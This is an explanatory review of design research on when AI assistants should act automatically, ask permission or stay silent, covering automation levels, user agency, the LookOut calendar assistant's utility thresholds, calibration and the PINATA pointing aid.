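# When AI assistance should act automatically and when it should ask first: designs that preserve user agency

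## What an assistant can do: act, ask, inform or wait

An AI assistant is software that carries out tasks for a person, such as arranging a meeting, editing a program or reminding someone to take a pill. Some assistants act only on command, while others also give proactive assistance, which is help the user hasn't requested. Designers of proactive assistants must decide how much the software may do before the user has agreed to anything. Engineers who build remote-controlled machines and aircraft have worked on this problem since the 1970s, as have researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers.

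A phone might detect that its user is struggling to read because she holds the screen close to her face, scrolls back over the same lines and keeps zooming in. It could enlarge the text immediately without telling her, enlarge it and show an undo button, or announce that it will enlarge the text in five seconds unless she taps "no". It could also ask her first, or leave the text alone until she opens the settings herself. A permission prompt is a question she must answer before the phone acts. A notice is a message that tells her what the phone has detected, has done or is about to do, and needs no answer.

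### The ten levels of automation

The usual scale for ordering these options has ten levels and comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced it in a review of how a human operator and a computer could share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a refined version in 2000, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Automation in Aviation*. The right-hand column below applies the 2000 version to the phone.

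| Level | What the computer does | On the phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The text stays small |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | A slider shows every text size |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Three sizes appear |
| 4 | Suggests one | A message recommends one size, and the user sets it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | "Enlarge the text?" Nothing changes without a yes |
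| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The text grows in five seconds unless she taps "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The text grows and a message tells her so |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The text grows, and the settings menu holds the explanation |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer decides to | The text grows, and a message appears if the software rates the change as important |
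| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The text grows, with no message and no way to object |

At levels 7, 8 and 9 the phone makes the same change to the screen, and the levels differ only in when it tells the user. It tells her immediately at level 7, when she asks at level 8, and when the software's own rules call for a message at level 9. Moving from level 6 to level 7 means she learns of the change after it happens instead of before. This hardly matters for text size, because undoing the change is nearly as good as vetoing it, but it matters a great deal for a payment or a sent message.

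Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical, with a sentence and a button, but they differ in what happens when the user doesn't respond. If the user is looking out of the window, the level 5 phone leaves the text small, while the level 6 phone enlarges it. In practice, the level 6 veto is only a notice if it expires before the user sees it.

The scale leaves out some things a designer needs. It doesn't account for undo, so a change the user can reverse with one tap and one she can never reverse may both be level 7. It also ignores who started the exchange. A slider that appears over the page she is reading and one she finds in the settings are both level 2, though only the first interrupts her.

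Gawron reports that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the computer's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A system can be high on the automation scale for some functions and low for others. For example, a phone might monitor and diagnose on its own but only suggest what to do. Intervention depth is how far the system goes on its own. It may prepare material in the background (such as a large-print copy of the page), suggest an action, or carry the action out.

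Designers of AI agents, programs that use tools such as a web browser to complete tasks in many steps, now use shorter scales. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. An approver responds only in risky situations specified beforehand, and an observer can do little more than watch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' own agents by risk, uses the same five roles and requires stricter controls as autonomy rises.

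These roles describe a whole working relationship, whereas the older levels describe a single decision. An agent whose user is an approver might work at level 5 for a purchase and at level 7 or 8 for everything else. Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles with an imagined agent that is asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms while she does the research. When she is a collaborator, it drafts a plan that she edits, and the two divide the work. When she is a consultant, she can comment on the plan and pause the agent, but she may have no way to take over the work. The agent's model and tools are the same in all three cases. They argue that autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement, is the developer's decision and is separate from capability. Even a very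 capable agent can still be designed to consult its user before each action.

### User agency and what people confuse with it

User agency is a person's ability to set their own goals and to have what happens depend on their choices. This dependence is causal, meaning that if the person had chosen differently, something different would have happened.

HCI researchers have no settled use of the word "agency". *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (Bennett et al., 2023) reviewed 161 papers and found that "agency" and "autonomy" referred to many things, including the sense of control, material independence and identity. The review separates several aspects that also appear in the phone example: who moves the slider (execution), who settles on the size (decision), whether the outcome fits what the person values, and whether the technology shapes her identity over time. For instance,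 a year of automatic large print might persuade her that she can no longer manage a newspaper. A design can leave one of these aspects with the user and remove another, so saying only that it "supports autonomy" conveys very little.

Agency is different from control of each step, though the two are easy to confuse because taking a step away from someone looks like taking away a choice. Bennett and colleagues discuss people with mild cognitive impairment who accepted vetoes on risky websites, giving up control over some of their clicks so that they could keep browsing independently. People can also control many steps without gaining agency. For example, a phone that made its user approve the size of every heading would not help her read the page.

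People can also feel that they acted when they did not. In electrical muscle stimulation, a device passes a small current through the skin to make a muscle contract, and people can feel that they made the movement themselves. Bennett and colleagues warn that felt autonomy can mask a reduction in real choice in this way. The risk extends beyond the laboratory. According to Calvary and Sahraoui's review chapter, *Contextual Adaptation of User Interfaces*, some games time their prompts to buy for moments when players are tired from making decisions. A player who buys something then may well feel that the purchase was their own idea.

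Guidance for designers sometimes conflates users' sense of agency with their actual control. *When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "agency preservation principle" for AI agents. The principle's stated aim is to preserve the user's sense of agency, and it requires that users can defer, reject or modify what the agent suggests. The requirement is a better guide than the aim, because a well-worded message could make users feel in control without letting them do any of these things.

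A user can also be satisfied with a result she has no say over. Suppose a phone resets its text to large every morning, and its user happens to like large text. She would say in a survey that she was satisfied, even though she couldn't have kept the text small if she had wanted to. She discovers this only when she wants small text, to see a whole timetable on one screen, and finds that the phone overrides her setting every morning.

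This affects how to read almost any study of an assistant. Evidence about agency has to come from what happened when people wanted something different from the assistant's choice: whether they found the undo button, whether their refusal stayed in effect, and whether the system did the same thing again the next day. A questionnaire about whether people felt in control measures a feeling, and a satisfaction score measures how much they liked the outcome.

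### Adaptive and adaptable interfaces

An adaptive interface changes itself in response to what it detects about the user or the situation, as when a phone resizes its own text. Users change an adaptable interface by hand, for example with a text-size slider. Calvary and Sahraoui make the same distinction and use "mixed-initiative" for adaptation in which both the user and the application take part.

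Most real designs are mixed because an adaptation has several stages, and different parties can control each one. Calvary and Sahraoui list seven stages: setting the goal, starting the adaptation, choosing what it will be, applying it, smoothing the transition from the old screen to the new one, explaining the change, and judging whether it worked. The phone might start the process when it detects trouble, then apply the size the user chooses. A third party can also control a stage. A daughter who sets up her father's phone and switches on "help with reading" has set the goal for him, perhaps without his knowledge.

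Leaving every stage to the user does not guarantee agency. A slider is useful only to someone who knows it exists and can find it, and this user would have to read a menu in small print to do so. Calvary and Sahraoui think wholly manual adaptation is probably even more disruptive than wholly automatic adaptation, because it demands so much effort from the user. This is their expert judgement, and they offer no measurement for it. They do cite tests of MyUI, a system that tried several ways of presenting adaptations to different users. Adaptations became more transparent and easier to control when users were in charge of them, but which presentation people preferred depended on the drawbacks and benefits of the change. These results suggest that no single level of automation suits every action.

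### Two ways to fail

An assistant that starts help by itself can act when the user does not want it to, or it can do nothing or ask first when she plainly wants it to act. Reading the situation correctly would prevent both failures, but sensors provide only part of the information needed. Jung and colleagues distinguish the scene, which an observer could record, from the context, which is what the scene means to the person in it. The same living room may be a user's own or a friend's, and she will behave differently in each. Similarly, someone whose face is close to a screen may have poor eyesight, may be admiring a photograph, or may be hiding a message from the passenger in the next seat and not want the assistant to double its size. The model is conceptual and has not been tested with users, so it describes the difficulty but does not show that an agent can overcome it.

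With a given set of sensors, a designer can mostly reduce one kind of failure only by increasing the other. A phone that enlarges text on slight evidence will annoy the photograph-lover, while one that waits for strong evidence will leave the person with poor eyesight squinting. How much evidence to require depends on how likely the user is to want the help and how bad each mistake would be. LookOut, a calendar assistant from 1999, turned this judgment into an explicit calculation.

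Asking lets the user correct a wrong guess before it does any harm, but it takes her attention, and a question with an obvious answer is already a small failure. Answering many permission prompts causes approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to the prompts, and a yes from someone who has stopped reading is hardly a choice. Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about agents whose users' approvals have become meaningless. Acting on a correct guess can still be a problem because, as Calvary and Sahraoui point out, people feel disturbed when a screen no longer looks the way they left it.

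### Why cognitive impairment makes the choice harder

Every option on the phone depends on the user's abilities. A permission prompt requires her to understand and answer a question, while a notice with an undo button requires her to see that something changed, judge whether she likes it, and work out how to reverse it. Cognitive impairment (reduced memory, attention or reasoning, ranging from mild cognitive impairment to severe dementia) can weaken all of these abilities at once. The person who most needs unrequested help may therefore be the least able to say whether she wants it, or to notice and reverse a mistake.

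Noticing is hard even for healthy professionals. Gawron describes a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which 18 airline pilots reported that 21 percent of their thoughts were unrelated to the task when the flight went to plan, compared with 7 percent when it did not. A person with dementia may not remember what the screen looked like a minute ago, in which case she can't picture what an undo button would restore.

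Silence also becomes harder to interpret. When she does not respond to "Enlarge the text?", she may be declining, may not have understood, or may have forgotten the question while looking for her glasses. At level 5, she goes without help she might have welcomed. At level 6, the phone makes the change anyway, which may bewilder her. A caregiver, meaning a relative, friend or professional who regularly supports her, could answer for her, but the choice would then be the caregiver's. The law on mental capacity, the ability to make a particular decision when it has to be made, limits when anyone may do that. Another option is to agree to a limit in advance, as the people who accepted vetoes on risky websites did while they could still weigh it. Such an agreement can remain in force after the person loses the ability to reconsider it.

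## LookOut: a calendar assistant that calculates when to ask

LookOut was a research prototype that added scheduling help to Microsoft Outlook, a program for email and appointments. When a user opened a message, LookOut could prepare a calendar entry, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) used LookOut to present a general rule for choosing among these options. Researchers at the time disagreed about whether to build software agents that act for people or better controls that people operate themselves. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, wanted designs that combined the two.

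### From an email to an offer

When a user opened an email, such as a colleague's "Can we grab lunch tomorrow?", LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule something. It used a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), which based the estimate on the message's header, subject and text. The classifier's initial training set contained about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar.

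If the probability was high enough, or if the user clicked its icon, LookOut worked out the date. It counted from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It had rules for phrases such as "grab lunch" that imply a time of day. It then opened the calendar, filled in an appointment and left the user to correct and save it. When it couldn't identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month instead.

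Even when LookOut acted, it only produced a draft, so a wrong guess opened an unwanted window but didn't accept an invitation or send a reply. The same rule needs very different numbers in an assistant that can do those things.

When the user was less likely to want help, LookOut asked first. She could agree, decline or close the message. If she didn't respond, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want help, then withdrew the question and did nothing. This is level 5 on the automation scale, where the system acts only if the user approves. In one optional mode, an animated character, like those in Microsoft's Office Assistant, asked the questions aloud. In manual mode, LookOut acted only when the user clicked the icon, though she could have it show a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have stepped in.

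### The rule and its two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the user wants to schedule something. Each option has one value if she does and another if she doesn't. Horvitz calls these values utilities and puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two values, weighted by how likely each case is:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

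EU(silent) = p × u(silent, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silent, unwanted)

EU(ask) = p × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(ask, unwanted)

The assistant picks the option with the highest expected utility. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best option changes where the top two lines cross.

To find where asking overtakes silence, let g be what the user gains from a question when she wants help: u(ask, wanted) − u(silent, wanted). Let c be what a needless question costs her: u(silent, unwanted) − u(ask, unwanted). The two options are equally good when p × g = (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

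p = c / (c + g)

The same formula gives the point where acting becomes better than asking. Here, g is what she gains by not having to answer a question, u(act, wanted) − u(ask, wanted), and c is how much worse a wrong action is than a needless question, u(ask, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted).

The following utilities are invented for illustration.

| Option | She wants to schedule | She does not |
|---|---|---|
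| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1 |

Silence is worth 0.4 even when the user wants help, because she can still open the calendar herself. Asking is worth 0.5 more than silence if she wants help and 0.3 less if she doesn't, so it becomes the better choice when the probability that she wants help exceeds 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Acting is worth 0.1 more than asking if she wants help and 0.7 less if she doesn't, so it becomes better than asking above 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. The assistant therefore stays silent below 0.375, asks between the two thresholds and acts above 0.875. If it had no way to ask, it would switch from silence to acting at 0.625.

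Changing one or two of the utilities can change this pattern a great deal:

| Case | Silent | Asks | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | Below 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.875 | Above 0.875 |
| Undo raises a wrong action from 0 to 0.6 | Below 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Annoying prompts lower asking to 0.7 / 0.5 | Below 0.625 | Only at 0.625 | Above 0.625 |

An undo button lets the assistant act at p = 0.5, when it is as likely to be wrong as right. The threshold for asking stays at 0.375, because the value of a wrong action doesn't affect the choice between asking and staying silent. Undo therefore replaces some questions with actions. If it made a wrong action worth more than 0.64, the assistant would never ask. But the figure of 0.6 assumes that the user notices the change and can reverse it. For someone who can't, a wrong action may still be worth close to 0, in which case the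 original thresholds apply.

The annoying prompts make the assistant quieter below 0.625, but above 0.625 it now acts in cases where it used to ask. At p = 0.7, it opens the calendar without asking and is wrong three times in ten. Poorly designed questions can therefore give users less say over what happens, even when the designer follows the rule exactly.

Horvitz describes similar shifts within a single day. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window is worse then. It falls when she has a larger screen, because the window covers less of her work, and when she is in a hurry, because missing help she wanted is worse.

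### Choosing the moment

Even a correct offer can come too early, so LookOut held back its offers until the user had probably finished reading the message. To estimate how long this would take, Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. The delay increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, rising slowly for short messages, then steeply, then levelling off. LookOut could also learn an individual's timing by observation, or wait for a fixed period that the user chose.

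Timing is one of twelve design principles in the paper, and several others bear directly on when to act and when to ask. Designers should account for uncertainty about the user's goals, weigh the benefits of acting against the harms, and use dialogue to resolve important doubts. They should also let users start and stop the service directly, limit the harm from poor guesses, and match the precision of the help to what the system knows. LookOut followed the last of these principles when it showed a whole week instead of guessing at a day, which Horvitz describes as "doing less" but doing it correctly.

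The paper reports no trial comparing people who used LookOut with people who did not. The case for the rule therefore rests on its reasoning, which depends on sensible utilities and accurate probabilities.

### Where the utilities come from

LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace with their own. They could also set the two thresholds directly, which is easier because few people know how to rate an unwanted window from 0 to 1. A threshold still implies a judgement about harms and benefits, and the designer makes that judgement for users who keep the defaults. Acting only above 0.875, for example, implies that the extra harm of a wrong action over a needless question is seven times the benefit of skipping a question.

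A general assistant would need utilities for thousands of actions. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) call this a major obstacle to putting the rule into practice, and they have a language model estimate the numbers. Their assistant, Gumbo, takes screenshots of a person's computer and builds up statements about that person, each with a confidence score. For instance, it saw a wedding invitation, inferred that one of the researchers might need a suit, and found somewhere to rent one within his budget.

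Before showing a suggestion, Gumbo estimates the benefit B of showing it if it is useful, the harm F of interrupting the user if it is not, and the harm M of withholding it if it is useful. Following the 1999 rule, Gumbo interrupts when the probability that the suggestion is useful exceeds F / (B + F + M). If the suggestion has no irreversible side effects, Gumbo also carries it out and presents the result. For example, it would look for a rental shop but would not order the suit.

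Too many suggestions still got through. Shaikh and colleagues traced this to the rule treating each action as independent, even though the tenth suggestion in an hour is less welcome than the first. They added a limit of one suggestion per minute, which caps the frequency of interruptions but doesn't estimate how much more disruptive they become as they add up.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assigns a fixed penalty to every question and acknowledges that this simplifies the real burden on users. A fixed penalty can't represent approval fatigue. In the coding agent Claude Code, that fatigue led to an automated check replacing many approval prompts. COACH, a system that guides people with dementia through hand-washing, also includes a penalty for prompting.

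The method that Dong and colleagues tested asks a question only if the expected improvement in the final decision is greater than the penalty for asking. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The exceptions came when the penalty was high. In a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses, the method asked too many questions and scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, while an assistant that asked nothing scored 0.

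### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

The thresholds make sense only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the user wants help in about 90 percent of the cases rated 0.9. Suppose the assistant reports 0.9 when the true probability is 0.75. With the original utilities, it acts, for an expected utility of 0.75, when asking would have given 0.85. If it instead reports 0.75 when the true probability is 0.9, it asks, for an expected utility of 0.88, when acting would have given 0.90. The overestimate loses 0.10 in expected utility, five times the 0.02 lost to an underestimate of the same size.

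*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that language models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and somewhat underconfident on the easiest ones. Predicting one person's tastes seems to be a hard task. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) used Luxembourgish data to test whether models could predict what individual users would "like" next. A small 8-billion-parameter model was right 54 percent of the time, while a simple statistical baseline built on each user's past behaviour was right 59 percent of the time. The model's average confidence was about 75 percent when it was right and nearly as high when it was wrong. The commercial model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite reached 69 percent accuracy, but the comparison includes no calibration figures for it.

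Gumbo's underlying user model did better. Eighteen people judged statements it had inferred from their email, and 76 percent of the statements were correct. When its confidence was off, it was usually too low. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.17, where 0 is perfect. A system that gave every statement a probability of 76 percent would have scored about 0.18, so the confidence scores added little information beyond the overall success rate, although the statements with the highest confidence were all correct.

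Even an accurate p may be the probability of the wrong thing. LookOut estimated whether the user wanted to schedule something, but the value of acting depends on whether it would schedule the right thing. If there is a 90 percent chance that the user wants an appointment and a 60 percent chance that LookOut has the right day, the draft will be right only about 54 percent of the time. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, at the same probability of need, a poor suggestion or a risky action can make intervention a bad choice.

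Tang and colleagues also note that an assistant learning from feedback gets a rejection when it makes a bad offer, but when it stays silent it may get no evidence of whether the user needed help. LookOut partly solved this by saving a message as relevant if the user opened her calendar within a set time after reading it, so it could learn from some of the occasions when it should have offered help.

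### Whether being asked has value in itself

In the worked example, asking is worth less than acting when the user wants help, because she gets the same appointment after an extra step. This counts a question only as a way to get information, but people may care about making a decision as well as about its result.

Economic experiments suggest that many people value the right to decide beyond any benefit it brings them. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to measure this value and found it in the large majority of their subjects. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) considered three possible motives in experiments in France and Japan. These were the desires for independence from others, for power and for self-reliance, and only self-reliance had a significant effect. This complicates the case for permission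 prompts, because someone who wants to do things for herself may get little satisfaction from approving an appointment that a computer has drafted.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied AI help in negotiations. People who preferred an adviser mentioned staying in control, while those who preferred an agent that negotiated for them mentioned saving mental effort. The study suggests that some people may care more about making the decision themselves than about the money they would gain by delegating it, but leaves this as a question for further research.

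Suppose that acting without asking costs the user 0.1 because she has lost the choice, whether or not she wanted the appointment. The values of acting fall from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and −0.1. (The negative number is harmless, since adding the same amount to all six utilities changes no decision.) The expected utilities are now

EU(act) = 0.9p − 0.1(1 − p) = p − 0.1

EU(ask) = 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p

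Asking is better than acting by 0.8 × (1 − p), so the two are equal when p is 1 and asking is better at every lower probability. The assistant still stays silent when p is below 0.375, but above that it has reason to ask however sure it is. A loss of 0.05 would have raised the threshold for acting only from 0.875 to about 0.94.

A defender of the rule can accept all of this. If people value being asked, the utilities can include that value, and the calculation works as before. Horvitz himself wrote in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007) that such decisions should consider people's preferences about collaboration. This works mathematically, but someone still has to choose a number for the value of being asked, and whether they choose 0.05 or 0.1 determines whether the assistant ever acts without asking.

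The company, the assistant or the user could choose this value, but none of them is ideal. A company that wants its assistant to seem effortless has a reason to set the value at zero. The assistant could estimate it from the user's behaviour, but a user who leaves an automatic appointment in place may be content with it or may not have noticed it. The user could set the value herself, as LookOut allowed, but she would have to understand what it meant, and she may want different values for lunches and medical appointments.

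In Tang and colleagues' model, expected benefit can't substitute for the user's permission. The assistant keeps a record of what the user has authorised, and only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change it. The assistant can't take actions outside the record, but it may ask for permission to do so. Accepting a suggestion doesn't authorise similar actions later. This protects the user from actions she hasn't consented to, but it works less well for small matters, where a strict requirement would bring back the constant questions that the 1999 rule was meant to avoid. Somebody must also decide which actions need permission.

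### Estimating what the assistant does not know

LookOut's designers or users had to set the value of a question in advance. Newer systems try to calculate it from what the answer might change. In the worked example, at p = 0.7, the best choice without asking is to act, which is worth 0.7. A truthful answer would let the assistant get the best outcome, worth 1, whether or not the user wants help, so the information is worth 0.3. Asking reduces the value by 0.1 if she wants help and by 0.3 if she doesn't, an average of 0.16. Asking is therefore worth 0.14 more than acting.

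*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to requests in ordinary language. In its method, REVOIR, a language model lists several things the user might mean, predicts the user's answers to possible questions, and estimates how much better the assistant would do after each answer. The method also accounts for the possibility that the assistant acts first and the user corrects it. Being able to correct an action makes acting more attractive, both because a correction limits the damage and because it supplies much the same information as an answer. In a question-answering test with a small model, REVOIR was the only method that made fewer demands on the user when corrections were possible.

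The researchers also tried REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of them, compared with 44 percent for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. The results show that well-chosen questions are more useful than many questions. But the users were simulated, and the penalty for each question was only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference scored 1, so we can't infer much about how often real people would tolerate being asked.

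An assistant should resolve some doubts without asking the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates facts that the assistant can look up, such as an order number, from choices that only the user can make, such as where a refund should go. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has an agent score its confidence in its next action separately from its doubt about the request. The agent should take care when choosing among many similar shirts, but ask the user when the request is for "a shirt" with no size or colour. Matsnev tested this on simulated household tasks, half of which had details missing. Averaged across five models, the separate scores improved a combined measure of asking when necessary and not otherwise by 73 percent over a single confidence score.

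Preferences also go out of date. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) classifies the evidence for a preference as established, uncertain or revised. An assistant can act on a preference the user has stated and never contradicted, but it should ask when the evidence is limited and change its behaviour when newer evidence contradicts the old.

The same probability can also rest on very different evidence. Suppose a home assistant estimates a 70 percent chance that a user wants the blinds closed. It may have watched her close them on seven afternoons out of ten, or it may know nothing about her and be relying on what other households do. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that the assistant should behave differently in these two cases. If it is relying on other households, it should ask what she usually likes, because it would learn from her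 answer. If it has watched her, it may have nothing more to learn, because her preference varies, and it could close the blinds and let her reopen them. They also suggest that users could limit the number of questions or name situations in which the assistant must not interrupt. No experiment supports these proposals, but they identify a case that LookOut's single probability can't represent, in which a user is hard to predict because her preference varies and more questions wouldn't help.

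## PINATA: a pointing aid for people whose ability varies

A user's abilities can vary as much as her preferences do. Someone with early-stage Parkinson's disease may control a computer mouse well at one time of day and badly at another, depending on when she takes her medication. Sleep and caffeine affect younger people's pointing, and pointing ability also changes gradually with age. Any fixed setting is therefore wrong part of the time. A setting that makes links easier to hit gets in the user's way when she is pointing well, but without it she misses links when she is pointing badly.

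PINATA (Pointing Interaction Notifications and AdapTAtions) is a Chrome extension that tracks pointing errors and offers help when they become frequent. An earlier program, PointAssist, analysed the small movements that make up each attempt to reach a target and slowed the cursor, without asking, when they indicated difficulty, according to *Pointassist for older adults* (2010). Aqueasha Martin-Hammond, Amy Hurst and their colleagues designed PINATA after several studies of how much of the detecting and helping people wanted a computer to do on its own.

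### Three ways to tell someone she is misclicking

Martin-Hammond, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Design Considerations for Adaptive User Interfaces for Accessible Pointing*, held design sessions with 30 people aged 18 to 34 and 8 aged 65 to 84. Participants watched videos of someone misclicking links, followed by three possible notices. One was an unexplained coloured bar at the top of the browser. Another was a dialogue box that interrupted the user until she clicked a button. The last was a browser add-on with performance statistics, which she could open or ignore.

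Five of the eight older adults wanted no notice, because they believed they would already know about their difficulties. Most of the younger adults wanted some notice. The bar confused people. The dialogue box was easy to see but intrusive, and younger participants pointed out that someone who was misclicking would have to hit another button. Some also associated unexpected pop-ups with malware. The add-on did better because it was optional, though a figure such as 70 percent accuracy felt like "being graded". Some participants didn't want other people to see messages about their difficulties.

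The sessions also compared automatic help with help that users switch on themselves. Roughly equal numbers preferred each, and some wanted a mixture. A year later, *Supporting Awareness of Pointing Behavior among Diverse Groups* (Martin-Hammond, Ali and colleagues, 2016) found that information about their pointing was of little use to people with a range of motor abilities unless it came with help.

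### The prototype study

*Designing an Adaptive Web Navigation Interface for Users with Variable Pointing Performance* (Martin-Hammond, Hamidi and colleagues, 2018) used a working prototype. The participants were 12 younger adults, 10 older adults and 5 people with early-stage Parkinson's disease. Of these 27 people, 23 had intermittent trouble with pointing, and most of them had found ways around it, such as scheduling computer time to avoid their worst tremors.

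Participants browsed a Wikipedia page while the prototype displayed a plain red bar, a larger bar, and a dialogue box. The last two had text and buttons for ignoring the message or switching on help, which enlarged the page. The researchers also demonstrated three ways of starting the help: the computer started it automatically, the user started it herself, or the computer suggested it and waited for her approval.

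Nobody liked the plain bar, while 63 percent preferred the dialogue box and 30 percent the larger bar. Most participants (78 percent) wanted the computer to suggest help and wait. Most also expected the help to be accurate (85 percent) and quick (70 percent), but they were less sure that it would do what they personally wanted. A woman with Parkinson's disease compared it to her iPad, which frustrated her by changing her words. One younger participant would have accepted one small automatic change, but wanted the computer to ask after that. Another woman with Parkinson's disease thought explanations would make computing less frustrating, because she would know that her motor impairment was causing the trouble, not the computer.

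Participants in 2015 disliked the dialogue box, which they only had to dismiss. In the later study it offered help, which may explain the change, although the two groups of participants also differed in age and ability. The even split between automatic and manual help disappeared once the researchers offered a full alternative in which the system suggests help and the user approves it. Being asked first may be acceptable both to people who want the system in charge and to people who want to be in charge themselves.

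Each participant used the prototype in a single session of about an hour, so the study couldn't detect approval fatigue or show how often people would be willing to answer the notices. The notices were also simulated. They appeared when participants clicked links, no matter how well the participants were pointing, so nobody experienced relying on the software's judgement. And because the plain bar lacked both an explanation and a help button, the study can't show which missing feature contributed more to its unpopularity.

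### How the finished system asks and helps

In the finished PINATA, the user chooses the larger bar or the dialogue box and sets how frequent her errors must be before a notice appears. At "sometimes", the most sensitive setting, the threshold is an average of one error every five minutes. An error rate is easier to understand than LookOut's probability thresholds, but it measures how much trouble she is having, and she may not want help.

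In an example notice from *The Participatory Design of an Adaptive Interface to Support Users* (Martin-Hammond, Hamidi and colleagues, 2017), the user reads that 75 percent of links in the last ten minutes "have been too small to click" and can choose to zoom in, ask for more information or ignore the notice. Because the wording attributes the problem to the links rather than her hands, the percentage may feel less like a judgment of her ability.

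The 2018 version helps with a bubble cursor, which has a wider selection area than an ordinary cursor's single point, so a near miss still selects the target. The researchers chose it partly because participants disliked large, unpredictable changes, and it doesn't alter the page's layout. In manual mode, the user switches the bubble on and off. In adaptive mode, its selection area grows as she makes errors more often. She can also make the area invisible.

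A user who accepts adaptive mode gives permission once for many later changes. The original offer is at level 5 on the automation scale, because nothing happens unless she says yes. After that, the cursor changes size by itself and she sees the result, as at level 7. But if she has hidden the selection area, she may not notice the changes. The 2017 design lets users confirm each offer of help at first and automate it once they know how the system behaves.

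PINATA also shows the user graphs of her errors over time and of the four websites where she makes the most, and she can delete this history. In the 2017 design, caregivers could change the settings too, so a relative could decide how often she heard about her errors. The researchers left a long-term trial of the finished system to later work, and they didn't study how people want the help to switch off again.

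### What people prefer and what makes them faster

People may prefer a design that does not serve them best. Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, measured preference and speed in the same experiment. Their 27 participants, all undergraduates, used three kinds of menu, each with four items in a separate quick-access section at the top. The menus differed in who chose those items.

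| Menu | Who chose the top four items | Average time, all 27 students | Average time, the 22 who customised properly | Students who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | The researchers, who knew which items the task used most | 307 seconds | 302 seconds | 4 |
| Adaptive | The software, from recent and frequent selections | 332 seconds | 327 seconds | 8 |
| Adaptable | The student, by clicking arrows | 319 seconds | 301 seconds | 15 |

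The students made 200 selections with each menu, took a break, and then repeated the same 200. They could customise the adaptable menu only during the break. The table gives the times for the repeat. The sequence of selections came from records of an office assistant's work in Microsoft Word. The researchers renamed the commands so that students who knew Word would not have an advantage. For example, "New" in the File menu became "Paris" in a menu of cities.

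The static menu was faster than the adaptive one whichever order students used them in, and six students complained that the adaptive menu was inconsistent. Students who customised the adaptable menu properly were as fast with it as with the static menu, even though the researchers had built the static menu with advance knowledge of the task. Having control seems to have made some students feel faster than they were, since 16 thought the adaptable menu was the most efficient although it was never significantly faster than the static one.

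The times also exclude customising, which took 142 seconds on average. Students who customised saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu, so they would need roughly 1,100 selections to make up that time. At the office assistant's rate of about 200 selections in four weeks, this would take five months. A setting that takes months to make up for the effort is a poor choice for someone whose pointing ability changes from morning to afternoon. This is the best argument for letting PINATA adjust the cursor itself.

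Three students customised nothing, and two filled the top section of only one menu out of three. Four of these five had used the adaptable menu first, before they had seen how useful a good top section could be. Findlater's thesis, *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004), followed this up by testing whether earlier experience of other menus made people more willing to customise. Experience with an adaptive menu may have done so, but the effect wasn't significant and the study had little statistical power. If the effect is real, the younger participant who would have accepted one automatic change had a sensible idea, because a brief demonstration could show people what they were being offered.

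### When help stops feeling like one's own action

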